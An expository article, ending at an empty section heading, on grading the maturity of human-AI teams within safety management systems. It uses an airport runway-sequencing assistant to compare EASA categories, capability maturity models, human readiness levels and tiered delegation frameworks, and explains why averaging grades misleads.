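# Maturity levels and checklists for human-AI teams within safety management systems

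## Human-AI teams, maturity and safety management: the basic ideas

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems whose tasks depend on each other. Engineers and regulators also use the terms human-machine teaming and human-autonomy teaming for much the same thing. Aviation, oil and gas, shipping and defence all have an interest in such teams, and whoever runs the operation has to judge whether a given team is ready for use. A maturity level, which grades how developed, tested and embedded a practice or system is, helps with that judgement. So does an assessment checklist, a fixed set of questions that an assessor answers with evidence. Both are most useful inside a safety management system (SMS), the policies, processes and records that an organisation uses to find hazards, control risk and check that the controls work.

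### Team or tool

Team members depend on each other's work, which distinguishes a team from a person using a tool. A soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map, but none of these has a job of its own that depends on the soldier's. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies review centred on military work, therefore counts them as equipment. It also doesn't count people as a team if they each report to an officer and receive separate orders. On this view, an AI system belongs to a team only if its work and the people's work depend on each other and it can do its share with some autonomy.

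*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) uses four degrees of interdependence from the psychology of work teams. In pooled work, each member contributes without dealing with the others. In sequential work, one member has to finish before the next can start. In reciprocal work, two members go back and forth, and in intensive work, everybody interacts at once. Hughes and Habli add life span as a second mark of a team, since a team normally lasts longer than a single exchange.

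Shared goals are harder to define. Researchers routinely include a common goal in their definitions, but Hughes and Habli reasonably ask what it means to share one with a machine, and whether the goal belongs to the task or to the whole team. The remaining feature of a team is that work can move between members during a job. NASA researchers cited by the National Academies committee make this one of their three tenets of teaming, and they want the human operator to direct how the work moves.

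The research literature uses the term "human-AI teaming" loosely. At one stage of their review, Hughes and Habli had 252 papers on the subject and excluded 111 because they used the phrase only to refer to the performance of a system that included people and AI, without describing the set-up further. The 53 experimental papers they finally analysed covered five types of team. The literature uses the same name for a person and an AI checking faces at the door of a restricted building and for two people and an AI flying a photographic reconnaissance mission, though these teams have little in common. Operators should therefore check what type of team produced a finding before applying it.

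### An assistant in the control tower

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes an example from HAIKU, a European research project on AI assistants for aviation. The Intelligent Sequence Assistant is a neural network for airports with a single runway. It computes the order in which aircraft will land and take off, and shows each aircraft's place in that order as a number on its electronic strip, the label for that flight on the controller's screen. Suppose an arriving British Airways flight is coming in faster than expected, so the gap planned for a KLM departure is now too small. The assistant moves the arrival up to second place, ahead of the departure, and marks the strip with an upward arrow. The controller can ask for the reason. If the controller does nothing, the change takes effect after a short time.

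HAIKU's developers hope for better runway use and fewer go-arounds, in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. The project's prototypes are early designs that are good enough for simulations with licensed pilots and controllers.

The controller and the assistant fit the characteristics of a team reasonably well. The controller works from the order the assistant computes, and each clearance the controller gives changes the traffic from which the assistant computes the next order. The two would work together shift after shift. But they are a modest kind of team, because the division of labour is fixed in advance.

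The rule about silence deserves more attention than the neural network. It corresponds to the sixth of the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten levels of automation, where the human has a limited time to veto an action before the computer carries it out. If that window were 15 seconds, for example, a controller talking a pilot through a go-around might well not look at the strips in that time, and the software would proceed as if the controller had consented.

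### The quarrel over "teammate"

Some specialists think calling AI a "teammate" does harm. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman doubted in 2021 that designers could deliver the perfect teammate, and warned that users might be deceived and disappointed. He prefers words such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make it clear that the person is in control. The National Academies committee conceded that the AI of 2022 fell well short of a good teammate but kept the word. It replied that military teams have long included animals, so a member need not be human, and that calling something a member does not give it equal authority or responsibility. More practically, it argued that a list of what a good teammate must do gives designers something to build towards.

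The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, objects on safety grounds to describing AI as a colleague. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* lists "Avoid Personification" among seven guiding principles and tells developers to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer. One reason is that responsibility shifts from the operator to the designer when automation takes over a person's job, and talk of artificial colleagues obscures this shift. The other is that a pilot who pictures a humanlike partner will expect humanlike mistakes, but software malfunctions are notably different, and nobody can reason with software in an emergency. So in the FAA's usage, AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot or part of crew resource management, the practice by which crews pool what they know and catch each other's errors.

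Much of the disagreement between this view and the March 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is about wording. One example in the guidance is a "virtual co-pilot" that shares tasks with the pilot and communicates in ordinary language, which seems to contradict this view. But EASA also notes that an AI system has only a representation of a situation, not awareness of it, and that the guidance uses the term "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading.

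The difference could matter for accountability. EASA holds that in human-AI teaming the end user remains accountable for the operation. The FAA holds the designer and the maintainer accountable for the AI unless the law assigns that responsibility to someone else. These positions address slightly different questions, and a court might accept both. But if the tower assistant fitted a take-off into too small a gap and nobody objected, the European wording points first to the controller and the American wording to the people who built and maintained the software.

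### EASA's six categories

EASA sorts AI systems by what they do and how much authority the person keeps. Authority here means the ability to decide without the other member's approval. The tower versions in the last column are illustrative.

| Category | What the AI system does | Person's authority | In the tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Predicts when each aircraft will reach the runway |
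| 1B, assistance | Supports a decision | Full | Suggests an order, which the controller enters |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically under the person's direction | Full | Suggests an order and applies it if the controller does not object |
| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions and actions under supervision | Partial | Works out the order with the controller and takes on extra tasks when traffic builds up |
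| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; the person can override after an alert | Limited | Runs the sequence and alerts a remote supervisor to trouble |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no person involved | None | Runs the sequence alone |

The 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2 in detail. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed new issue that extends to Level 3, and accepted comments until 12 August. A conference paper by EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, for automation that gathers and analyses information with no direct user and no link to a decision.

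EASA distinguishes cooperation (2A) from collaboration (2B). In cooperation, the AI system helps the person reach the person's own goal. Designers set the division of tasks in advance, and the person and system do not need a shared understanding of the situation. In collaboration, the person and system work jointly towards a shared goal, exchange information about the situation, and reallocate tasks in real time. In one of EASA's examples, an AI system manages an aircraft's speed while the pilot handles attitude and trim. In both categories, the overall set of tasks that either may take on is fixed. At 2B, a task can move between the person and the system, but they never both hold it at once.

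HAIKU's researchers put the sequence assistant in 2A. If the automatic step were removed and the controller had to enter every change, it would drop to 1B. A higher category could be argued for, because a change can take effect without anyone having approved it, and EASA tells applicants who are in doubt to assume the higher level. Category 2A still seems right, because the assistant neither renegotiates tasks nor shares a picture of the traffic in EASA's sense. But 2A also requires that the person can check every decision and step in on every action. Testing is needed to show whether a controller can do so within the veto window.

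The categories in the table, from 1A to 3B, measure a system's autonomy, not the maturity of the team that uses it. EASA gives some support for reading them as stages of progress, since it relates the levels to the order in which industry plans to introduce AI, starting with assistance, then teaming, then more autonomy. But EASA fixes a system's category during development, based on the highest capability the system offers, and the category does not change with years of service. Suppose a tower has used a 2A assistant for five years, with trained controllers and a well-kept record of its errors, while a 2B prototype has run for two weeks in a simulator. The tower has a much more mature team, even though its system is in the lower category. At 3B, no person is left in the operation, so there is no team whose maturity could be assessed.

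### Readiness levels, safety management and checklists

Engineers have long used technology readiness levels (TRLs), which NASA devised for its own projects, to measure the maturity of technology on its own. The levels run from basic research at 1 to proven operational use at 9. Around the middle of the scale, a component works in the laboratory, and at 6 a prototype works in conditions close to the real ones. A sequence assistant that performs well in realistic simulations might be at about level 6. That rating would be little evidence of whether controllers notice the assistant's mistakes. Human readiness levels are a companion scale meant to fill this gap.

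An SMS covers the whole operation. The International Civil Aviation Organization requires one in aviation, and it has four components, which *The Role of Safety Management Systems* (Ziakkas, Bokas and Henneberry, 2026) applies to human-AI teaming. Safety policy sets out who is responsible and what the AI may do; in the tower, it would state that the controller makes the final decision on the runway order. Risk management identifies hazards and chooses controls for them, and Ziakkas and colleagues want analysts to consider problems between person and machine as well as broken equipment. Safety assurance checks in daily operation that the controls still work, for instance by tracking how often controllers override the assistant. Safety promotion covers training, communication and a culture in which staff report odd behaviour by the software. Ziakkas and colleagues base their case for using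 an SMS this way on theory and regulation; they did not validate any particular system or measure the results.

The word "checklist" covers two things in this field. An assessment checklist is for people judging a design or an operation, usually at a desk and with time to look for evidence. EASA has adapted one from the European Union's questions on trustworthy AI, and the HAIKU project has written another. An action checklist is for a crew to confirm each step as they carry out a task. For the tower, an assessor might ask whether the screen shows how much time remains before a change takes effect, and want to see simulator results. A controller coming on shift might confirm that the assistant is switched on and that the order on the strips matches the traffic outside.

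Action checklists cover only situations that somebody foresaw. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, cite research on major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions contributed to 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases the pilots had to work out a response themselves because there was no checklist or set procedure for the malfunction.

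### How such teams fail

Aviation went through a similar change when airlines introduced glass cockpits, which replaced dials with screens. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* reports that a spate of "automation-assisted accidents" followed. Four kinds of failure recur in writing on human-AI teams, and they tend to reinforce one another.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It grows as the machine succeeds, because a controller who has seen the assistant get the order right several hundred times has less and less reason to check the next change closely. Some operators instead trust a system too little, as EASA warns, and lose whatever benefit it could have provided.

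A person can also lose situation awareness, the grasp of what is happening and what is about to happen. A controller working with AI can lose track of the traffic or of what the software is doing about it. Explanations given on request help only if the controller already suspects that something needs explaining.

Skills fade without practice. The FAA observes that a pilot's proficiency depends on how often the pilot performs a task, and that automation that reduces workload in normal operation can increase it when something fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" that operators of highly automated systems need more training, because the interventions left to them are rare and crucial. For example, a controller who has not built a landing sequence by hand for a year will have to do so when the assistant fails, quite possibly in bad weather.

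Unclear responsibility is partly a legal problem and partly a workload problem. Neogi and colleagues describe a mismatch in which one member of the team has the authority to act while another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible member has to monitor the other, which is itself a task. They argue that how well people monitor depends a good deal on the design of the displays and the job, and that the old finding was that people are poor passive monitors, not that they are simply bad at monitoring, as is commonly believed. In the tower, the assistant can change the order but the controller is responsible for the runway, so the controller has to keep watching the strips. Supervising the assistant therefore adds back some of the work it was supposed to remove.

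## How the maturity of a human-AI team can be graded

The maturity of a human-AI team can be graded in four areas: the technology, the fit between system and user, the team's working practice, and the organisation. Each can be at a different stage, and a good grade for one is weak evidence about the others. When a manager asks whether the tower's sequence assistant is ready, an engineer may report that the neural network orders traffic well, while a human factors specialist may have found that controllers struggle to stop a change in time. The controllers may have no settled habit for dealing with pending changes when they are busy, even though the safety manager can produce a signed policy and a training budget.

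Technology readiness levels cover the first of the four, and human readiness levels mostly cover the second. Scales named "human-AI" or "human-centred" usually mix two or more. Xu (2026) suggests in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* that the technology should be kept apart from the rest because a human-AI system's performance depends on how well the people and the AI complement each other, as well as on how capable each of them is. The US military has no settled way of grading the whole. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for people who test systems during development, lists as a challenge that the department's models and measures of human-autonomy teaming are "not yet comprehensive or mature".

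### Five levels from software engineering

The staged scale comes from software engineering. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense funded the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University to find a way to identify contractors that could deliver software on time and within budget. The engineer Watts Humphrey and his colleagues graded how a contractor worked rather than the programs it produced, on the theory that a firm with a disciplined process delivers more predictably than one that depends on a few talented people. The institute published the resulting capability maturity model in 1991. The model's five levels appear below, with an illustrative version for the working practice of a control tower.

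| Level | In a software firm | In a tower with the sequence assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Initial | People improvise, and success depends on individuals | Each controller decides alone when to trust the assistant |
| 2, Repeatable | Managers plan and track projects, so a team can repeat an earlier success | One shift has worked out a routine for pending changes and sticks to it |
| 3, Defined | The whole firm follows a documented process | Every shift trains on the same written procedure, including what to do when busy |
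| 4, Managed | The firm measures its process and products and controls them by the numbers | The tower counts late and missed vetoes and acts when the count rises |
| 5, Optimizing | The firm uses its measurements to keep improving the process | The tower tries out changes to the training or the veto window and keeps those that help |

The levels are cumulative, so a firm holds level 3 only if it meets every requirement of levels 2 and 3. Good measurement can't make up for missing project plans. The names of the levels are less dependable than their order, because the institute's later model, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), moved "Managed" down to level 2 and called level 4 "Quantitatively Managed". A supplier that describes its process as managed could therefore mean level 4 of the earlier model or level 2 of CMMI.

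The model grades the organisation and its working practice. A firm at level 5 can follow a disciplined process and still build the wrong product. Similarly, a tower at level 5 in the table could be running an assistant whose predictions are mediocre, though its staff would know how good those predictions were.

British defence work adopted the five levels largely unchanged. Niteworks, a partnership between the Ministry of Defence and industry, built maturity models for a range of projects, and its *Tech Insight Maturity Modelling Guide* reports that the levels were highly consistent across projects and aligned with CMMI. The elements to be graded could be chosen, and Niteworks advises choosing them to suit whoever will act on the findings. If three people are responsible for the work on people, organisation and tools, the model should have elements that match their jobs. This is sensible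 because somebody is then responsible for acting on each low grade, but a subject for which nobody is responsible may not be graded. In the tower, engineers are responsible for the software, a training department for the courses and a safety manager for the SMS, but quite possibly nobody is responsible for what a controller does when an arrow appears on a strip during a busy hour.

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) applied the staged form to human-autonomy teaming in a 2018 capability maturity model, for use alongside risk assessment and other measures. A teaming scale needs these other measures because a maturity level shows how well established a practice is, but not how bad a failure would be. Two control towers with the same grade face very different risks if one handles ten flights a day and the other six hundred.

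Dstl later used a simpler scale, the "Common Maturity Framework", for uncrewed maritime systems (Stockel, 2023). Its stages include a minimum viable product ("Will it do the job?"), a minimum viable capability ("Make it useful?") and a "war winning capability". The questions are easy to remember, which helps in a large programme. But the scale starts with the technology and covers the user only at the next stage, so the sequence assistant's developers may already have fixed the length of the veto window before anyone asks whether controllers find the assistant useful.

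### Grading the organisation

*Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (Winby and Xu, 2025) applies the staged model to organisations that build or use AI. It keeps four of the original names and calls the second level "Developing". At level 1, projects start without input from users, and any attention to human factors is isolated. At level 2, the organisation interviews some users and runs basic usability tests. Level 3 requires a standard process for ethical review and formal human-centred steps in every AI project. At level 4, the organisation collects measurements, acts on them, and continuously monitors users' feedback and trust. At level 5, human-centred practice is part of the business strategy, and the industry recognises the organisation as a leader.

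Each level comes with suggested metrics, which vary widely in quality. At level 3 they include task success rates, time on task, and how well users understand the system's predictions, all of which could be useful in a control tower. Several other metrics track progress through the design method that Winby and Xu themselves recommend, such as the percentage of implementation steps completed. One metric at level 5 is the number of product changes made in response to user feedback and ethical evaluations. A high count could mean trouble in a control tower, because every change to the assistant needs a new safety review and makes some of the controllers' experience out of date, though frequent changes may be a healthy sign for a shopping website. Another metric, recognition by the industry, measures reputation.

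The chapter presents two organisations as having applied the model. The Mayo Clinic used AI to predict how long appointments would take and let staff change the schedule; scheduling accuracy improved by 18%. IBM used AI to estimate which employees might leave, with dashboards that let managers question the estimates. The publications cited for these cases date from 2023 and 2022, before the model appeared, so Winby and Xu assigned both to level 2 retrospectively. The cases may be good examples of human-centred design, but they can't show that two assessors would agree on a level, or that an organisation at level 4 gets better results than one at level 2. Winby and Xu concede that the lack of standard measurement tools makes it hard to assess maturity at all.

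For the tower, the model would grade the airport company or the software developer. It could show that the developer had never involved controllers in the design, which is useful to know early, but it would not show whether the controller on duty can stop a bad change.

### Grading a person's authority to decide

Peta Chirgwin, a consultant with experience of automated mining, observes in *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems* (2026) that an operator can fully understand a situation and still not know whether they are allowed to act. The Human Authority Index is meant to measure this. It has 14 items in four groups, each worth 25 points out of 100.

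| Group | Items and points |
|---|---|
| Decision clarity | Ability to override (8), a named owner for the decision (7), escalation (6), access to explanations (4) |
| Cognitive sustainability | Operators' current skill (10), mental load (8), a role that needs real expertise (7) |
| Psychosocial safety | Influence over outcomes (7), freedom to raise concerns (7), meaningful work (6), fair monitoring (5) |
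| Work design | Allocation of tasks and authority (10), training and competence (9), interface (6) |

The items are good questions, and some of them seldom appear on engineers' lists. The item on skill, for instance, is whether operators could intervene effectively "now, not theoretically". The index covers three of the four dimensions, because it includes the interface, the team's habits and the organisation's attitude to blame. It does not cover the AI's accuracy.

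Adding up the points can give a high score to a system with a serious failure. Chirgwin weights items within each group by how serious a failure would be, and override has the highest weight in its group, decision clarity. But each group is capped at 25 points, and decision clarity divides them among four items, so override gets only 8, fewer than training. A system that nobody could override could therefore still score 92. Chirgwin allows assessors to adjust the weights to the setting, but even if an assessor doubled the weight of override to 16 and reduced the rest to keep the total at 100, the same system could score 84. Any summed score has this problem unless a single item carries most of the weight.

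Chirgwin illustrates the index with two versions of a remote centre that oversees driverless trucks at a mine. In the bad version, operators on 12-hour shifts watch more than 20 trucks, get many false alarms and feel like babysitters. In the good version, designers have cut the alarm categories from 11 to 4, the screen shows why a truck stopped, and reports of near misses have risen by 34%. Chirgwin describes the scenario as illustrative rather than empirical, so the 34% is not a measured result, and Chirgwin doesn't score either version. The index is still a conceptual model, and Chirgwin lists comparing scores with safety outcomes as one of the next steps.

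### Moving up on evidence

Winby and Xu give objectives for each level but no numerical threshold for moving up and no rule for moving back down. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) provides both. It is a framework for office teams that hand work such as code and reports to AI, and it sorts each task into one of four tiers. At Tier 1, a person does the work with some help from AI. At Tier 2, the AI produces the output and a person reviews all of it before delivery. At Tier 3, people check only a sample afterwards, starting at 20% if the team has no track record. At Tier 4, the AI works alone within set limits, and people handle exceptions and audit the work periodically.

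The team chooses a tier by rating four things: how well structured the task is, how easily a person can verify the output, how much harm an error would do, and how well the AI has performed on this type of task. The levels of the last rating, from lowest to highest, are unproven, emerging, established and mature. For a well-structured, easily verified task on which the AI is mature, the matrix gives Tier 4 if an error would do little harm, Tier 3 if it would do moderate harm and Tier 2 if it would do serious harm. The performance rating can rise only through evidence gathered at lower tiers. An AI system starts as unproven on any task it has never done, even if it excels at others.

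Promotion takes at least three work cycles from Tier 1 to Tier 2, five more to Tier 3 and eight more to Tier 4. With the two-week cycles in Bara's example, reaching Tier 4 takes at least 32 weeks. During that time, the team must keep its error rate below a threshold and make no critical errors. The people who check the output must also confirm that they have the means to do the checking the next tier requires. Demotion is immediate after a critical error, after two cycles in a row with too many errors, or when the team has too few people to check the work. Any member can trigger it without asking permission. Bara made demotion easier than promotion because teams under pressure to deliver tend to hand over too much to the AI too soon.

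Under these rules, the tower's assistant can go no higher than Tier 2, however good its record, because a wrong runway order can do serious harm. Tier 2 requires a person to review every output before it takes effect, but the assistant is designed to put a change through if the controller does nothing. If controllers can verify a new order only with some effort in the time available, which seems likely, and the assistant's record is established but not yet mature, the matrix puts it at Tier 1. HAIF comes from office work, where a reviewer can usually take another hour, so the tower need not treat these results as binding. Still, the conflict with Tier 2 suggests that the silence rule is a problem, as did the comparison with Sheridan's levels.

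HAIF's tiers, like EASA's categories, measure autonomy, not maturity. The rating of the AI's performance is closer to a measure of maturity, but it covers only the technology. A separate HAIF rule covers working practice by requiring people to do a task without AI at regular intervals once the task reaches Tier 2.

Bara describes the numbers of cycles as reasoned estimates that need calibration. The number of cycles is also a weak measure of evidence, because a cycle might contain five checked decisions or five thousand. A standard statistical rule uses the number of checked decisions instead. If people have checked *n* independent decisions by an assistant and found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If a team checks ten decisions in each of eight cycles and finds nothing wrong, *n* is 80 and the true rate could be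 nearly 4%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 checked decisions without a serious error, drawn from the kind of traffic the assistant will face. Changes that went through unchecked do not count towards this total.

Bara tried out the framework on an invented six-person software team and included mistakes by both the AI and the developers. The AI writes a flawed test that the team's sampling misses, so the team starts checking 25% of the tests instead of 15%. One developer commits a file without review. Another admits to not having written a test from scratch in three months, so the team schedules a cycle without AI. The example shows that the rules fit together and how a team might use them. Bara leaves field trials to future work, so no one yet knows whether real teams would demote an AI system when the rules require it, particularly when the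 system saves them several hours a week.

### Combining the grades

Suppose assessors grade the tower from 1 to 5 on each of the four dimensions, using the software levels as a rough guide. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| Dimension | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 4 | For six months, engineers ran the assistant alongside live traffic, without letting it change anything, and measured its errors |
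| Fit between system and user | 3 | In the simulator, controllers read the strips correctly and found the veto |
| Working practice | 1 | In trial shifts, each controller handled pending changes differently, and nobody practised sequencing by hand |
| Organisation | 4 | The airport has named an owner for the assistant, pays for training and reviews the error counts monthly |

The average is 3, so the tower passes if the airport requires a 3 for live use. Under a minimum rule, the lowest grade decides, so the tower gets a 1 and fails. The minimum rule gives the better answer here because the controllers have no shared way of catching a bad change, and neither an accurate neural network nor a monthly meeting will catch one in time.

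Averaging has a second fault, which would remain even if no dimension were dangerously weak. An average depends on the sizes of the steps between grades, but the grades are ordinal, which means they give only an order. A 4 is better than a 3 and a 3 is better than a 2, but nobody has established that the two steps are the same size. Any other set of numbers in the same order would work equally well as grades.

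The ranking of two towers by average grade can depend on the numbers used to label the grades. Suppose a second tower has grades of 3, 3, 3 and 2, which average 2.75, so it ranks below the first tower, which averages 3. If the assessors believe that the step from pure improvisation to any shared routine is by far the largest, they might relabel the five grades as 1, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The order of the grades and the evidence stay the same, but the first tower now has 7, 6, 1 and 7, an average of 5.25, and the second has 6, 6, 6 and 5, an average of 5.75, so the second now ranks higher. If an airport used these averages to decide which tower should get the assistant first, its decision would depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

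The second tower's lowest grade is still higher than the first tower's after this relabelling, and would be after any other that preserves the order of the grades. But the minimum rule compares grades across dimensions, so a 3 for technology has to mean about as much as a 3 for working practice, and assessors rarely have grounds for saying that it does. A safer rule is to set a separate pass mark for each dimension, for example 4 for technology and 3 for each of the others, and to require all four. This uses only the order of grades within each dimension. As with the cumulative rule in the software model, strength in one area cannot make up for a gap in another.

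Each compulsory pass mark also raises the chance of wrongly failing a good system. Suppose a tower deserves to pass on every item, but the assessors wrongly fail it on any given item 5% of the time, independently of the others. With four compulsory items, the chance of at least one wrongful failure is about 19%. With 14, the number in the Human Authority Index, it is about 51%. An operator that made all 14 compulsory would hold back good systems about half the time, and its staff would soon learn to argue with the assessors or to mark generously. Reserving compulsory marks for the few items whose failure nothing else can compensate for makes more sense. Override and operators' current skill are obvious candidates. The remaining items can guide improvement without blocking approval.

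Adding and averaging are appropriate when the numbers are real quantities and a high value on one can make up for a low value on another. Minutes of delay from different causes, for example, add up to total delay. But even real quantities can't always make up for one another. A tower could measure the accuracy of its predictions and the speed of its vetoes precisely, and a good result on one would still not make up for a poor result on the other.

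For most purposes, an operator doesn't need a combined grade. CMMI offered a "continuous" form alongside the staged one, which gave an organisation a separate level for each area of work. Four grades fit on one line of a report, and a manager who sees "4, 3, 1, 4" knows where to spend money. The best argument for a single number is that boards and procurement officers have little time to compare many systems. A report can give them the pass or fail decision with the four grades beside it.

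### Do teams mature along one line?

All the staged scales rest on the assumptions that a team moves through the levels in order and that one level describes the whole team. Some evidence from naval work counts against at least the second assumption. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, examines how one operator might supervise a fleet of uncrewed boats. It splits each decision into the four steps of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide and act), a model common in military planning, and applies an eight-level NASA scale of autonomy to these steps.

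They first designed two interfaces, each using a single level throughout. At Level 4, the system proposes tasks and the person picks one. At Level 6, the person sets goals, and the system chooses and carries out tasks, which the person can override only after they have begun. Two experts in naval operations worked through a scenario in three steps, from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither level was better overall, and each had strengths in different situations. The researchers then built a mixed version in which the system gathers and interprets information largely at Level 6, with detailed data available on demand, and offers ranked options at Level 4. The system carries out routine manoeuvres automatically but needs the person's approval for safety-critical actions. Two further experts evaluated this version, and the researchers concluded that the preferred level differs by step and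 by context.

The study asked only four experts for their opinions on a concept in an invented scenario, and it examined autonomy rather than grading maturity. Still, it weakens the case for any scale that assigns a team one level of autonomy and treats a higher level as progress. A navy that moved from Level 6 at every step to the mixed version would have lowered the system's autonomy at two of the four steps, quite possibly because of what it had learned.

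The same division is useful for grading working practice in the tower. The assistant observes traffic, works out that a gap has become too small, chooses a new order and applies it. After a few weeks, controllers might be well practised at using its arrival predictions but still be beginners at stopping a change that is about to take effect. A single grade would hide that difference. It would be better to grade the last step separately, because that is when a mistake affects the runway.

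A label such as "human-approved" could also easily earn the mixed design a higher grade for human control than it deserves. In one version of what van Tuijn and colleagues call "human-approved execution", the action goes ahead after explicit approval or after a visible countdown expires. The countdown option is the tower's silence rule. Assessors should therefore grade what happens when the person does nothing.

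The assumption that teams only move upwards is even weaker. Skills fade without practice, including, Bara warns, the skill of catching the AI's errors, and the technology may be improving in the meantime. On the illustrative scale, a tower could go from 3 to 5 for technology and from 3 to 2 for working practice within a couple of years. Its average would rise from 3 to 3.5 despite the decline in working practice.

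Other setbacks are sudden. A software update can change which errors the assistant makes, while controllers keep watching for the old ones. Several experienced controllers may retire in one summer. Demoting the team is reasonable in either case, but it hands more of the sequencing back to controllers who may be out of practice. An airport with a fast-demotion rule therefore has to keep manual sequencing in its training programme.

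## Human readiness levels

Human readiness levels (HRLs) mainly grade the fit between the system and its users, one of the four areas in which a human-AI team can mature. They run from 1 to 9, parallel to the technology readiness levels, and a manager can use them to see how far a project has got in making its technology safe and effective for people to use. Despite the name, the scale rates the technology, not whether a particular controller is trained and alert.

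The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a US professional body, turned the scale into a standard, ANSI/HFES 400-2021. *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (HFES, 2021) is a draft of the standard, which the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved in September 2021. After an ANSI audit, HFES (2023) proposed limited changes to the standard.

### Why technology readiness was not enough

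A technology can work as designed and still fail when people use it. *Applying the HRL Scale to Human-Machine Teaming* (See, 2020) gives the example of the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile that the US Army fielded at TRL 9. Its designers had assumed that soldiers would operate it perfectly, but firing it took 18 steps. When soldiers operated it, the probability of a kill was 30% lower than the design figure. See concludes that a human readiness scale would have exposed the problem before the missile reached the troops. This is plausible, but the figures come from a 1986 newspaper article and the conclusion cannot be tested on a past project.

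Salazar, See and colleagues point out in *Understanding Human Readiness Levels* that a technology readiness level (TRL) covers a system's components but not the people who use them. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, interviewed 26 designers and developers there and found that product teams tended to neglect the human side and seldom consulted human factors specialists. The staff liked the idea of a human readiness scale but feared that it would add to systems engineers' workload. The scale therefore copies a format that engineers already know. *Maturation of the Human Readiness Level Scale* (See, 2020) traces its development from a proposal in 2010 to a final working group of 38 specialists from 25 organisations.

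### What each level requires

Levels 1 to 3 cover research, levels 4 to 6 cover demonstrations, and levels 7 to 9 cover full-scale testing and use. The tower examples below are illustrative.

| HRL | What the project must have done | In the tower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explored the human abilities, limits and risks that bear on the idea | Studied how controllers build a landing sequence in their heads |
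| 2 | Set design guidelines, described the main tasks and looked at errors with comparable systems | Interviewed controllers who have used older sequencing software |
| 3 | Analysed the tasks in detail and turned users' needs into requirements | Set the share of bad changes that controllers must be able to stop |
| 4 | Tested models and simple mock-ups on parts of the task and compared designs | Tried out pictures of the strips and several veto windows |
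| 5 | Tested working prototypes on realistic parts of the job, with users from outside the design team | Had licensed controllers handle a stream of arrivals in a simulator |
| 6 | Tested a functional prototype on the full range of tasks, in a high-fidelity simulation or the real setting | Simulated whole shifts, including go-arounds and a failure of the assistant |
| 7 | Tested the final development version in the operational environment | Installed it in a working tower for trials |
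| 8 | Tested and approved the finished product in real operations | Had controllers use the release version on live traffic under test conditions |
| 9 | Put the system into regular use and monitored how people perform with it | Tracked missed vetoes, errors and training needs year after year |

Many of the same evaluations are repeated at each level from 3 to 8, under increasingly realistic conditions. At HRL 4, students or colleagues may stand in for the real users. From HRL 5, the test users must be independent of the design team, and at HRL 6 they must represent the full range of people who will do the job. Users include the controller and maintenance staff, such as the technician who restarts the assistant after a fault.

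HRL 6 is the last level at which developers can change the design without excessive cost or delay. By HRL 7 they have essentially frozen it, and the specialists' main task shifts from recommending improvements to checking that the developers have made them.

### How questions and exit criteria decide a level

Each level comes with a set of yes/no questions, an exit criterion and a list of evidence to produce. See calls the questions "triggers" because they prompt specialists to consider whether a topic matters for their project. A 2020 version of the scale had 74 questions. The 2021 draft has 99, with the number per level ranging from 4 at HRL 1 to 15 at HRL 3.

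Several of the questions bear directly on human-AI teams. One at HRL 2 is "Have potential sources of human error and misuse been identified?" In See's version, HRL 3 includes "Have candidate human-machine function allocations been evaluated?" A function allocation is a way of dividing the work between the person and the machine. For the tower, the developers could answer yes only if they had considered at least one alternative to the silence rule, such as making the controller confirm every change. At HRL 8, See's list includes "Have human use issues been satisfactorily resolved?"

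Qualified human factors specialists first decide which questions apply to the project and which of those must be answered yes. They then gather the evidence, which for the middle levels includes updated task analyses, performance data and a test report. If the answer to every required question is yes, the system meets the exit criterion and moves to the next level.

For questions about performance data, a test must be held and specialists must find its results satisfactory. For example, users' workload ratings from a test at HRL 4 must fall within an acceptable range before the level can rise. But the draft lets the specialists set that range. One project might tolerate controllers missing one bad change in ten, and another only one in a thousand, and both could report HRL 6.

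Handley (2025) notes in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)* that the standard defines the levels but gives no process for generating the data behind a rating, so it relies on an organisation's existing policies. *Implications of Human Reliability Analysis for Human Readiness Levels* suggests borrowing performance criteria from human reliability analysis, which estimates what kinds of errors people make with a system and how often. These criteria would at least give assessors a numerical basis for discussing a rating.

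Specialists need some freedom to choose the questions, because a scale that covers helmets, dispatch software and leadership courses includes many that won't fit every project. But specialists who work for the project may feel pressure to drop awkward questions. An operator can reduce this risk by having them settle the list of required questions before anyone sees the test results.

The draft also lets a project move from HRL 6 to HRL 7 when its prototype does not meet a guideline that the specialists consider critical, as long as everyone has agreed on a plan to resolve the problem. A buyer who sees "HRL 7" should therefore ask for the list of unresolved issues as well.

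### The tower assistant at TRL 6 and HRL 4

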